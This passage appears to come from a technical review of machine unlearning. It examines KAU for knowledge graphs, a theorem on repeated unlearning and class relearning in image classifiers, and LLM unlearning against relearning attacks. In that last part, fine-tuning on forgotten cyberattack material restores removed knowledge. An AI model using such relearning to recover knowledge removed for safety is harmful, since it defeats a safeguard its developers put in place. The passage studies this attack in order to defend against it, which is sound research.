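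KAU samples retained facts and plausible invented ones to stand in for new facts, then looks for changes that keep the forgotten facts unlikely both before and after training on these stand-ins. It does this by minimizing a forgetting loss computed after the model's predicted response to that training. The formula for what survives later training assumes fixed gradients, squared error and gradient descent. The experiments used a ranking loss and the Adam optimizer for later training, so they test the prediction outside its assumptions.

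Leakage was measured by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by each correct answer's position in the model's ranking. With one type of embedding on the graph FB15k-237, a projection like P reduced leakage from 0.0250 for a plain forgetting loss to 0.0158, and KAU's graded prediction reduced it to 0.0111. Adding a kernel-based projection to GraphDPO, an existing method for such graphs, made little difference. Because each fact involves only three vectors, KAU needs a small, sparse system of equations instead of a full kernel matrix. It still requires retained facts about the affected entities.

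### The theorem on repeated unlearning

Later requests can also interfere with earlier ones. In their work on plasticity collapse, Shi and colleagues combine gradient ascent on each forget set with descent on retained data. For squared loss in a linearized network, request t changes the displacement d from w0 to

d_t = A_t d_(t−1) − c_t, with A_t = I + M_f − βM_r.

M_f is the learning rate times J_fᵀJ_f divided by the number of forget examples, M_r is the same for the retain set, β is the weight on the retained loss, and c_t depends on the labels.

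The theorem assumes that all the requests share a set of directions that each A_t maps into itself, and that M_f exceeds βM_r by at least some ρ > 0 within these directions. Then t requests multiply the length of any vector in the set by at least (1 + ρ)^t. With ρ = 0.05, 50 requests would multiply the length by more than 11.

Shi and colleagues argue that real weights don't grow like this, so something must counteract the growth. Later updates might avoid the shared directions, which would make new requests less effective, or they might cancel earlier updates, which would bring forgotten data back. The theorem doesn't establish either outcome, and the term c_t can cancel the growth without them. For example, if the model fits every label exactly, the gradients are zero and the weights never move, even though A_t still expands vectors.

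The condition on ρ is also restrictive. If the forget and retain sets are random samples of the same data, M_f and M_r are similar, so β must be below 1. The theorem can't apply to training on retained data alone, because that training has no M_f term.

The experiments tested five methods on image classifiers, and each request covered either 1% of the data or a whole class. For random images, accuracy on the last forget set was on average about 33% higher than when the same method handled a single request. This increase also appeared in plain fine-tuning on the retain set, so the theorem cannot fully explain it. Shi and colleagues treat lower forget accuracy as better, which is not the right target for random images.

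The results for whole classes are stronger evidence, because a retrained model should have zero accuracy on a removed class. Two methods that use random labels made the model forget many classes at first, but later requests caused it to relearn them. With SalUn, one of the two methods, this happened to most of the classes removed in requests 35 to 60.

Shi and colleagues also found that later updates shrank and aligned less with the main direction of change. They present this as evidence for the theorem, but they estimated that direction from the updates themselves. Large early updates would dominate the estimate, and this alone could make small later ones appear unrelated to it. The analysis doesn't require computing a kernel matrix and also covers methods that use no retained data.

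### Language models

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, apply a similar linear analysis to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They divide its internal activations on the forget set into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If the variance along a direction is s², their theory predicts that T steps of relearning reverse a fraction

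1 − exp(−c s² T)

of the unlearning change, for some constant c. This is the same kind of exponential as in gradient flow, where errors along large eigenvalues disappear first. In the experiments, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the largest components and much less along the small ones.

MCU removes the largest components from the activations before computing the forgetting loss. It was tested by unlearning material about cyberattacks, then fine-tuning on 80% of the forget set and asking questions about the other 20%. The original model answered 57.6% correctly. With RMU, which pushes activations toward a random vector, accuracy after relearning was 54.6%, and adding MCU lowered it only to 53.9%. MCU helped more when RMU was combined with CIR, which removes the largest components from the gradients. Adding MCU to that combination lowered accuracy after relearning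 from 50.5% to 43.3%.

A linear approximation is easiest to justify for small changes to a model, and the changes in these experiments were larger. RMU alone lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.1% to 52.8%. The pattern of recovery fits the theory but does not establish that the network stayed close to linear. Xiao and colleagues do not compute a kernel matrix, and they judge success by resistance to relearning rather than agreement with a retrained model.

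Language-model developers may also lack the full retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a null-space projection to protect other abilities, and replaces the retain set with text related to the forget set and general text such as Wikipedia articles. A projection protects only the directions found from its examples, so abilities missing from the substitute text may still suffer.
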